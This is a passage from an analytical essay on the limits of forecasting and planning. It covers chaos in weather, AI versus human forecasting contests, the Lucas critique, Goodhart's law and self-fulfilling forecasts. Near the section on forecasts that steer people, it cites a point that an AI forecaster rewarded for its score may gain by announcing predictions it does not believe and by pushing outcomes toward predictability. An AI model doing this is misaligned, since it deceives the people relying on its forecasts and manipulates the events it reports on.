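where *δ* is the starting error, *Δ* is the largest error the user can tolerate, and *λ* is the rate at which errors grow. This is the pinball formula with time in place of bounces. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, contrast it with a stronger claim that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Lorenz proposed that some fluids have a finite horizon that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

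A fixed horizon is possible because small whirls of air change faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, a whirl half as wide turns over in about 63% of the time. Suppose the largest whirls take five days to turn over, and an error at any size needs one turnover to spread to whirls twice as wide. An error that starts in very small whirls then spoils the whole forecast in 5 + 3.1 + 2 + … days, counting back from the last step. The total never exceeds 13.5 days, however many smaller steps we add. Tracking whirls down to a thousandth of the largest size already gives 99% of that limit.

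In real air, friction smooths out the smallest whirls, so the series stops and the simple formula applies again below that size. This doesn't help forecasters, because errors there grow extraordinarily fast. For example, in a wind of 10 metres a second, whirls a kilometre wide turn over in about 100 seconds. On Valadão and colleagues' estimates, extending the forecast by another 100 seconds using measurements below that smallest size would mean shrinking the starting error by a factor of about 10^13,700.

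The limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted remains uncertain. Lorenz's 1969 model left out some of the processes that drive weather, and he later accepted that criticism. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, list estimates from more realistic simulations. One suggests that cutting today's errors in starting conditions to a tenth would allow useful forecasts of about 15 days in the middle latitudes. In others, with almost perfect starting conditions, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

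Machine learning has reduced the first kind of failure. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on about 40 years of weather records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, and use far less computing. An earlier estimate had put the records needed at 10³⁰ years, partly because it assumed that forecasters would search the past for a day almost identical to today. The records had seemed hopelessly short largely because forecasters lacked a better method, so we should be wary of claiming that people have found most of the regularities in another field.

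Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, GraphCast, to test the horizon. They took 732 forecasts for 2020, compared each with the actual weather, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to improve the fit. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a set of 61 forecasts fitted to 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. They conclude that some starting conditions allow forecasts far beyond two weeks.

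But finding those starting conditions required knowing the weather in advance, so nobody can use the method to make a real forecast. The adjustments may have corrected faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The main set of forecasts, which they fitted to only 14 days of weather, stayed better than the originals until about day 30. But a forecast that has been steered close to the truth for two weeks in effect starts fresh on day 14, so it could last until about day 30 even if the atmosphere can be predicted only about two weeks ahead.

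Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason to doubt that such models can measure the horizon. They trained neural networks to run the weather backwards, which ought to be practically impossible because friction destroys the traces of what came before. The networks were still usefully accurate 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which record the weather at widely spaced points and times and so omit the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. Pangu-Weather has versions that forecast in time steps of different lengths. Switching from the 24-hour version to the hourly one brought error growth closer to what Lorenz described, and shortened useful forecasts from 9.3 days to 2.0.

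A model trained without data on the motions responsible for the two-week horizon can't show that the horizon doesn't exist. GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts instead of one, also seems to underestimate how fast errors grow at very large and very small scales, according to an evaluation cited in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small motions may affect large ones only weakly, in which case the absence of a strong effect in the models is accurate. The horizon is therefore less certain than it was, though nobody has used these methods to forecast past it in real time.

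### Is society like the weather?

A system can be complicated without being chaotic. A tax code has thousands of rules, but someone who earns a dollar more usually owes a few cents more, and an accountant with enough patience can work out the bill. In a system like this, more reasoning keeps improving predictions.

Large numbers of people, like the customers at Mrs. Fields, can be easier to predict than one person. If each of a million shoppers is equally likely to buy or not, and they decide independently, the number of buyers will usually be within about 1,000 of 500,000 because their differences cancel out. If they copy one another, an early accident can spread, and the forecast may be badly wrong. Large effects from small causes are not enough to establish chaos, though. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so a tiny change could have altered the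 outcome. But that sensitivity came from a threshold in the election rules, and in most elections a few hundred votes don't change who wins.

Evidence of chaos in the strict sense is thin. AI Impacts reports that traffic can flow chaotically and finds some signs of chaos in financial markets, but it warns that chaos is hard to distinguish from noise in systems with so many variables. It also says it has little expertise on societies. The University of Kansas's *Chaos theory may explain instability in US economy* (2020) describes an argument by the economist William Barnett and his colleagues that a central bank may itself introduce chaos by actively adjusting interest rates in response to the economy. That would make inflation harder to control, but the result is about a mathematical model, and economic models are harder to check than weather models. Meteorologists can run a simulation twice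 from slightly different starting points and check it against new weather every day, while economists have only one history, recorded in quarterly figures that are later revised.

We don't know how much of society is chaotic, and the answer probably depends on what the planner is trying to predict. The number of pensioners in ten years is much easier to forecast than the date of the next financial panic. A planner can also prepare for events without knowing when they will happen. For example, one commenter on the pinball post suggests dealing with hurricanes by changing tax and insurance rules decades ahead, so that governments stop subsidising expensive houses on exposed coasts.

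Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the comparison with weather in a reply to Barak and Edelman. The usual mathematics of chaos concerns systems that stay within bounds. The pinball can't leave the board, so once the error is as large as the board, the starting position no longer helps predict where the ball is. Kosoy pointed out that resources and technology have no comparable upper limit on the scales that matter here. Economic growth and technical progress have continued over long periods without settling into a fixed pattern, so an early advantage need not disappear.

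It can be easier to predict which of two countries will be richer in the distant future than in the near future. Suppose two countries start equally rich, one grows by an average of 4% a year and the other by 3%, and independent random shocks move each country's growth by about two percentage points from year to year. The probability that the faster-growing country is ahead is about 63% after one year and 99% after fifty, because its advantage grows in proportion to time while the shocks partly cancel out.

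The example assumes that the difference in growth lasts for fifty years, which rarely happens in real countries. In reply to Kosoy, one of the essay's authors distinguished a predictable trend from the chaotic fluctuations around it, and argued that a fairly simple rule predicts the trend about as well as anything can. If so, a smarter planner would gain little from trying to predict the trend better. But a planner that could change the trend, for example by inventing better machines, would gain a great deal without forecasting the fluctuations.

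### Can anyone predict what people will know?

The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument against long-range forecasts that does not depend on chaos. He summarised it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

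Popper's first premise is plausible over a century but much less plausible over a year. Next year's inflation depends far more on wages, oil prices and interest rates than on what scientists discover before then.

Popper supported the second premise by arguing that no predictor, human or machine, can predict all its own future results. If a scientist could work out on Tuesday exactly what she will discover on Friday, she would have discovered it on Tuesday. This rules out knowing the full content of a discovery in advance, but it leaves open the possibility of predicting roughly what the discovery will make possible. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, without knowing all the inventions this would take.

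The argument also applies only to a predictor's own knowledge. A fast reasoner can predict what a slower one will find. For example, an AI that proves a theorem today can tell what mathematicians would have proved in ten years. But Popper extended the argument to whole societies of predictors, so an AI in such a society still couldn't foresee everything that it and its rivals will learn.

By the unlimited-reasoning test, Popper's limit is partly cognitive. Unlimited reasoning would leave no theorems to discover, but new experiments would still take time.

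Popper thought his argument still allowed conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if somebody takes a given action. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", meaning small reforms whose results people can check. This is close to Lindblom's advice, and it suits some planning problems better than others. An official can forecast the effect of tighter credit on next year's prices without knowing what physicists will discover, but a hundred-year energy plan written in 1900 would have left out nuclear power.

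## Have AI forecasters reached the limit of what can be foreseen?

Chaos and the growth of knowledge are both reasons to expect a limit on political foresight, but they don't show how close people already are to it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasts of geopolitical events such as elections have a high irreducible error, and that human forecasters have almost reached that minimum. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams aided by simple software.

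Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible forecaster would make using all obtainable information. It is environmental by definition, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, better reasoning can add little to political forecasting. They left some room for argument about what would count as a meaningful lead, and they were unsure how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration (for example, saying "90%" about things that happen 70% of the time).

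### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who gives a party a 70% chance of winning has not made a mistake just because the party loses. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The most common rule is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

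Suppose the best possible forecaster would give an event a probability of *q*. Someone who says *p* can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error, and (p − q)² is the error a forecaster adds by saying *p* when the true probability is *q*. If *q* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21, and one who says 0.9 expects 0.25. Judges see only the total, because nobody knows *q* for an election. A score of 0.25 could come from a perfect forecaster of coin tosses or from someone who gives each sunrise a 50% chance.

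ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, turns the Brier score into an index by taking its square root, subtracting that from 1 and multiplying by 100. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always says 50% would score 50 (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The forecasting website Metaculus compares two forecasters by the probabilities, p₁ and p₂, that they gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question the score is 100 × ln(p₁/p₂), so a score of −20 means the first forecaster gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the second.

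### Professionals against bots

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI systems, or bots, chosen for their results on other questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bots lost by 11.3 points a question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 8.9 in the fourth. The gap widened to 17.7 and 20.03 points in the first two quarters of 2025, then shrank to 1.25 in spring 2026. If the professionals had given an outcome a 60% chance, a gap of 20.03 points would mean the bots gave it 49%, and a gap of 1.25 would mean they gave it a little over 59%.

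*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots lost to the professionals by only 0.26 points in the summer season. Two equally good teams would usually finish further apart than that by luck alone. The published p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so either team may have been better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

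Bots have gone further in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. AI systems took the first two places in September 2026, the first win for an AI, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The result surprised the forecasters, who had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%, according to the essayist Scott Alexander in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). In the summer of 2025, a bot that Metaculus built on one of Google's general-purpose models had come 37th out of 551, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*. But a Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. It also ranks individuals, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

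ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified by their records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these systems came from the company Cassi AI. Harford gives the October scores on the index as 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, and 62.8 for members of the public.

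The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about teams is fair, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim depends on it.

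### Beating the price

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see the market price, which serves as a crowd's estimate of the probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined how much 527 entrants added to that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the market without the correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge those two that way because other people had singled them out beforehand.

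Dominus describes the entrants as losing to the price they were given, which is slightly unfair. The benchmark scores them against the price on the day their forecasts were due, ten days after the one they saw. Traders had more information by then, and the later price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the earlier one. But even measured against the earlier price, three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying that price would have done.

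Much of the models' accuracy on market questions also comes from seeing the market price. The Institute's own test models, which have no special tools, scored 51.5 on these questions without the price, barely above guessing, and 68.1 with it. The superforecasters saw prices too. People and machines that start from the same price and adjust it slightly will tend to make similar forecasts, whether or not either is near the limit of what anyone could know.

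### Two ways to read a tie

AI and human forecasters would be expected to tie if both had reached the same limit. They would also tie for a while if AI were overtaking people and happened to be level with them in 2026. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone, because two forecasters get the same Brier score when their own errors are equally large, even if those errors aren't zero.

Disagreement between the two sides is more informative. If both had reached the limit, they would both forecast *q*. Suppose one forecasts 70% and the other 90%, and they score equally well over many questions. Averaging two different forecasts gives a Brier score lower than the mean of their two scores by a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts, which is 0.01 here. So if two forecasters tie but often disagree, neither has reached the limit, because their average beats both.

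The Metaculus teams disagreed in spring 2026. The professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, according to Metaculus. The confidence interval implies that the gap between their scores on a single question typically varied by about 18 points, so where the professionals said 60%, the bots could easily have said 50% or 72%. A year earlier the figure was about 42 points. The teams have been converging, which could mean that both are nearing a limit or that both have started reading the same news with the same AI tools. The remaining disagreement shows that some improvement is possible, though averaging a 60% and a 50% forecast lowers the Brier score by only 0.0025 relative to the mean of their two scores.

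We can only guess how much more a better forecaster could gain. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves explains why he expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. In a 2010 study of American sports and film revenues, he and his co-authors found that prediction markets were barely more accurate than very simple statistical models. Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches uncertain. Good forecasters beat a crude guess by about 0.04 on the Brier score in sport, while Metaculus's professionals beat one by about 0.13, so politics must be more predictable than football.

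Alexander then estimates the limit of AI forecasting by analogy with earlier advances, such as the lead chess programs have built over the best human players. On his figures, if good human forecasters give a 50% chance to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. He thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will do much better than the best people. He says his numbers are very rough, but they show that he and Reeves disagree less than they seem to, since neither expects AI to predict events almost perfectly.

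There are other signs that AI forecasters have room to improve. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) points out that forecasting bots came close to the best people even though they couldn't open some ordinary web pages. He works with Preseen, a company that builds these bots, but the fault he describes is easy to check and probably easy to fix. In business forecasting, Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that an AI predicted quarterly results more accurately than the analysts' consensus for 40 of 50 companies. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, the AI would do this well about once in 80,000 tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the companies share the same economy, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. However, analysts may be easier to beat than superforecasters, and a company's quarterly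 revenue is a much narrower question than an election.

A clear and repeated AI lead would refute the claim that people are near the limit. A convincing test would compare the AI with a team of the best forecasters, who could talk to each other. Both sides would answer the same new questions at the same time, without seeing a market price. The test would also need many questions. If the gap on a single question still varies by about 18 points, a hundred questions are enough to reliably detect a lead of five points or more, but detecting a lead of two points takes more than 600.

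Showing that Narayanan and Kapoor are right would be harder. Their view would become much more plausible if AI stayed level with people at forecasting for several years while improving at everything else. But bots that rely on market prices would also level off, at about the accuracy of the market. *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI's forecasts of American interest-rate decisions matched the market but did no better, and its explanations cited market trackers as a main source. A plateau would therefore be better evidence if it also appeared in bots that had never been given market prices.

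### Thirteen thousand facts about a child

Sociologists have run a contest that comes closer to measuring a limit, because many teams worked on the same data and the organisers already had the answers. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and their colleagues held the Fragile Families Challenge in 2017 and published the results in 2020. They used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables about each by the time the child was nine. From these data, 160 teams submitted predictions of six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

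The organisers measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always guessing the average),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for ones no better than the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be for someone who guessed the average every time. A simple regression using four variables did almost as well as the most elaborate machine learning. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, which is what one would expect if they had all extracted nearly everything the data had to offer, or if they had all missed the same things.

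To find out what had gone wrong, Lundberg, Salganik and others interviewed 40 of the families, and in 2024 they published an account that divides the error into two parts. The first is learning error, which arose because the teams had data on only about 2,100 families, far too few to show how 13,000 variables combine. The second comes from what was missing from the data. The survey omitted some factors and measured others badly, and some events, like the death of a parent when the child was twelve, had not yet happened when the child was nine. Lundberg and his colleagues call this second part irreducible, but it is irreducible only for someone restricted to that survey, since a better questionnaire would remove some of it.

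Both parts are mainly environmental by the unlimited-reasoning test. An unlimited reasoner could not recover answers that nobody wrote down, and it would still have only 2,100 families to learn from. It would learn more from them than the teams did, but how much more is unknown. The teams used the methods of 2017, and better methods can extract far more from existing data, as they did with decades of weather records.

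The result matters less for planners, because governments seldom need to know what will happen to one child. A housing department needs to know roughly how many families will face eviction next year, and unexpected outcomes for individual families largely cancel out in that total. The result matters more for policies that select particular people, such as a programme that offers help only to the families most likely to need it.

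### Forecasts a planner can use

Almost all scored contest questions are about what will happen within a few months. Two typical questions from the spring Metaculus contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. But an administrator choosing a policy on inflation needs a forecast of what would happen under each option, and some of these forecasts must look years ahead.

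Forecasting companies already sell answers to conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some condition is met, but there is little evidence that the answers are good. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about 2025, the AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers told him in November 2026 that AI was probably still worse than the best people at conditional questions, and that they expected to have a proper measurement within months.

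Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose prices are under pressure in half of all years, and the central bank tightens credit in 80% of those years but only 20% of calm ones. In years of pressure, inflation is high 60% of the time if the bank tightens and 80% if it doesn't. In calm years, the figures are 10% and 20%. Tightening therefore helps in both kinds of year. But because the bank tightens mostly in years of pressure, inflation is high in 50% of years with tightening and only 32% of years without. A forecaster who correctly reported those two numbers would make tightening look harmful. The planner wants to know how likely high inflation would be if the bank tightened regardless of the kind of year. The chance would be 35%, compared with 50% if the bank never tightened.

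Alexander describes a remedy in which the forecaster asks the question separately for each combination of background facts, such as whether prices are already under pressure. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a human team, but an AI could work through them with some computing time. To this extent, the obstacle is cognitive. The remedy fails if an important background fact is missing from the list or nobody has measured it.

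Nobody can score a forecast about a policy that the government did not adopt, which makes progress hard to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision, and replay it many times to see what difference the change made. The results should show whether AI can tell causes from coincidences, though real countries don't follow rules as simple as the game's. Randomised experiments offer another test. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and their colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions of the effects in 70 American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. That is impressive for a model that is now obsolete. But those experiments measured how people answered a question just after reading a message, not how a policy such as a new tax changes what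 people do over years.

Long-range forecasts have hardly been tested, because the tests take so long. In 2026, Alexander asked two companies' systems to estimate the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring only if the three don't share the same mistake, and no one can check before 2040.

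People's record at long-range forecasting gives some idea of what to expect from AI. In 2023, Tetlock and his colleagues reported on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. How far ahead people can forecast evidently depends on the subject, just as the number of pensioners can be predicted further ahead than a financial panic.

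New technology may be among the hardest subjects to forecast, as Popper's argument would suggest, and any plan for the 2030s depends on progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI had solved one by November. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

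AI has already made forecasts far cheaper. The 7% estimate took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars. An administrator could compare a thousand possible credit rules for $8,000, and repeat the comparison every month as new figures came in. This would relieve the shortage of analysis that Lindblom complained of, provided that the conditional forecasts were good. It would help most with small changes whose effects appear within months, because the administrator could soon check those forecasts.

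## What happens when people react to the plan?

Unlike a pinball, people change what they do when they hear about forecasts, rules and targets. An administrator comparing a thousand credit rules therefore has to know how banks and borrowers would behave once they understood each rule, which may differ from how they behaved under the old one.

People's reactions to a forecast can make it come true or make it fail. If newspapers predict that a bank will collapse, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the collapse, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. A radio forecast of a jam on a bridge can be self-defeating, because drivers may go another way and leave the bridge clear.

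### A tax credit that comes and goes

Economists in the 1970s used past data to estimate how much people spend and invest, then simulated a new policy as though those habits would continue. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected that the habits are people's best responses to the policies they expect, so a new policy will change them. This is now known as the Lucas critique.

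One of his examples was the investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the price of new machines from their taxes. Governments used it to encourage investment in a slump, so firms had to believe it was temporary. But the standard estimates of its effect assumed that firms expected every tax change to be permanent.

With Lucas's figures of 14% a year for interest and 15% a year for wear, a year's use of a machine priced at 100 costs 29, which is 114 (the price plus interest) minus 85 (the machine's value after a year). A permanent 10% credit cuts the price to 90, but it also lowers the machine's value next year, because buyers will be able to get new ones at a discount too. The year's use now costs 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1, a saving of only 2.9.

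Now suppose the credit lasts a year at a time and is off for five years on average. A year's use of a machine costs 102.6 − 85 = 17.6 while the credit is on. It costs 30.7 while the credit is off, because there is a one-in-five chance that the credit will return and reduce the value of a machine the firm has just bought. The difference is 13.1, or about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit. If the credit came and went every other year, the ratio would be about 7. Lucas thought allowing for delays in investment would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat, but a model that fitted past data well could still be badly wrong about the credit.

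The same problem affects the administrator's trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Models of the time implied that a country could keep unemployment lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, only unexpected inflation raises output, so the gain disappears once people expect the higher rate.

Better reasoning would help a great deal here, since Lucas worked out the effect of the credit from what firms want and expect. But this calculation works only if firms understand the policy. Lucas thought that no "conceivable" future model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take those citizens "into their confidence".

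This is a problem for incrementalists too. An administrator who adjusts credit a little each year, following no announced pattern, is making the kind of policy Lucas thought hardest to forecast. A planner who published a rule and kept to it would find forecasting easier. Lindblom could reply that small mistakes are easy to correct, and that a government committed to a rule is less free to correct them.

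### The eight-minute target

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. His *Goodhart's law* (2018) explains the background to this remark, which is now known by that name. Central banks trying to control inflation had each targeted the measure of the money supply that had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money measures and national income had broken down, and those the banks had relied on had broken down the most.

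Goodhart meant the remark as a joke, based on limited observation. Luck may explain part of what he saw. A measure chosen for having the best past record tends to have been lucky, so it will probably do worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to the target.

Bevan and Hamblin (2009) give more detailed evidence in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, which examines a British target for ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. From 2002 the government made the target part of a public ranking of services in England, and the heads of failing services risked losing their jobs. Only 3 of 32 services had met the target in 2000–01, but 26 of 31 reported meeting it in 2004–05.

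Inspectors then found that staff in about a third of the services had altered the recorded times, which in some cases left a spike just under eight minutes and a gap just above. There were also allegations that some services had moved ambulances into towns, where they could reach more calls in time, at the expense of rural patients.

Even so, the target worked, and the measure was still related to good care, though less closely than before. The inspectors estimated that altered times had added at most 6% to any service's results, while performance had improved by up to 20%. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland had the same target but no public ranking, and their ambulances still reached fewer than 60% of urgent calls in time.

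A planner with unlimited reasoning would have noticed the gap above eight minutes at once. They would also have foreseen that services might move their ambulances, and written a target with fewer loopholes. The planner could not have removed every loophole, because nobody records everything that matters about an emergency, and the crews would still have known more about each call than the planner.

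### Can a public forecast still come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Herbert Simon proved much the same in a parallel paper on election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both results hold if the predicted quantity stays within bounds and people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome.

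Suppose a radio station announces the share *p* of drivers that it expects to use a bridge, and the share that then uses it is

0.6 − 0.2p.

If the station announces 0.6, only 0.48 of drivers use the bridge. If it announces 0.5, exactly 0.5 do, so the forecast is correct. A correct forecast always exists if the outcome varies continuously with the announcement. On a graph of the outcome against the announcement, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Both are between 0 and 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

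A curve with a break can jump over the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. For example, if 0.6 of drivers use the bridge whenever the station announces a share below 0.5, and 0.4 use it otherwise, every announcement is wrong. Even a forecaster with unlimited intelligence could not find a correct public forecast, because none exists.

A million drivers with different tolerances for crowding would produce an almost smooth curve. Breaks in the curve are more likely when somebody applies a cut-off. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses the example of school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability falls below a fixed threshold.

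Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not know it. As Palacio-Vera points out, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. The radio station could do without this knowledge by announcing each day's traffic as the next day's forecast. Starting from 0.6, it would announce 0.48, 0.504 and 0.4992, and soon settle at 0.5, because each error is a fifth of the one before. But if drivers reacted so strongly that each extra point in the forecast removed more than a point of traffic, the errors would grow.

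Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty. This can happen even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

A planner can prevent people from reacting to its forecast by keeping it private, but it still has to act, and its actions may reveal the forecast. If a ministry quietly buys wheat because it expects a bad harvest, traders may notice the purchases and raise their prices.

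### Forecasts that steer people

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can handle sudden jumps in how people react by choosing at random between two forecasts. The radio station could toss a coin each morning and announce either 0.5 or a number just below it. Half the time 0.4 of drivers would use the bridge, and half the time 0.6 would, so the forecasts would be right on average but wrong by 0.1 every day.

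Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can learn to make forecasts that are right on average by watching what happens after each one, however abruptly people react. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. This is practical for a website with millions of visitors, but a government that passes one budget a year would need a very long time to get enough trials.

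Forecasts that are right on average may also be of little use. In another of Perdomo's examples, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. Someone who mixes forecasts of 50% and slightly more is right on average, but has a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as for forecasting 50% on every coin toss. Someone who always forecasts 0% makes the event happen 1% of the time and gets a better score, 0.01. Always forecasting 100% gives the same score.

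The best scores in this example come from making the event more predictable. According to a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points*, an AI forecaster rewarded for its score gains both from being accurate and from making the outcome easier to predict, so it may score best by announcing a prediction it does not believe.

A planner may care more about the outcome than about its score, and can use people's reactions to get the outcome it wants. Palacio-Vera finds that when everyone wants to do what others do, as in a bank run, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even if nobody could have made a correct private one. If workers and shops believe a central bank's promise of low inflation, they seek smaller wage and price increases, which helps keep inflation low. The bank therefore needs credibility. Unlimited reasoning would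 help it choose what to promise, but could not by itself make a distrustful public believe it.

### Matching pennies

Opponents are harder to predict than the public because they try to predict the planner in return. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that even perfectly rational opponents can't always learn to predict each other, however long they play.

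The main example is matching pennies. Players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the pennies match, and otherwise B wins. The prizes are treats such as an ice cream or a milkshake, and neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each one. Suppose B has been alternating between heads and tails, so A confidently expects tails next and plays tails. If B is good at predicting A, B expects A to play tails and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong.

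Both can predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random and the other knows the odds. But a strictly rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails seem exactly equally good. For B, this requires her forecast of the chance that A plays heads to equal an exact figure, such as 49.3%, that depends on her tastes. B bases her forecast on the game so far, which could have gone in only a finite number of ways, so she has only a finite number of possible forecasts. If her tastes could have been anything within some range, the probability that one of these forecasts exactly matches that figure is zero. At least one player must therefore be predicting badly.

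This simple argument covers players who care only about the current round. The theorem extends it to players who plan ahead, at least one of whom never learns to predict the other. In their published abstract, Foster and Young say that predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", a weaker claim than the "almost every time period" in their working paper.

The theorem assumes that one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and that equilibrium requires both sides to use every option some of the time. The players' payoffs stay fixed, but each player is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs and learns only from the other's actions. Players also always take the better option, however small the difference. The last assumption matters a great deal because a player who didn't mind a tiny loss could toss a coin every time, and the opponent could learn the odds.

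The theorem doesn't show that strategic behaviour is unpredictable in general. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour. In many situations, people also have no reason to surprise each other, such as when they choose which side of the road to drive on. The theorem would not apply to a planner that could read a rival's plans or inspect its software, because the planner would be learning from more than the rival's actions.

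Failing to predict an opponent also doesn't mean losing. Either player can roughly break even by tossing a fair coin every round, even against a stronger reasoner. Suppose a person trying to play at random switches between heads and tails 60% of the time. An AI that noticed this would win 60% of rounds, but only until the person started using a coin. This defence works when the options are about equally good, as for a smuggler choosing between two similar roads. It would fail badly in chess, where most random moves are bad.

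The players in the theorem already reason perfectly, so unlimited reasoning can't remove the obstacle. That makes the limit clearly environmental, though it applies only to certain contests.

### When the others have AI too

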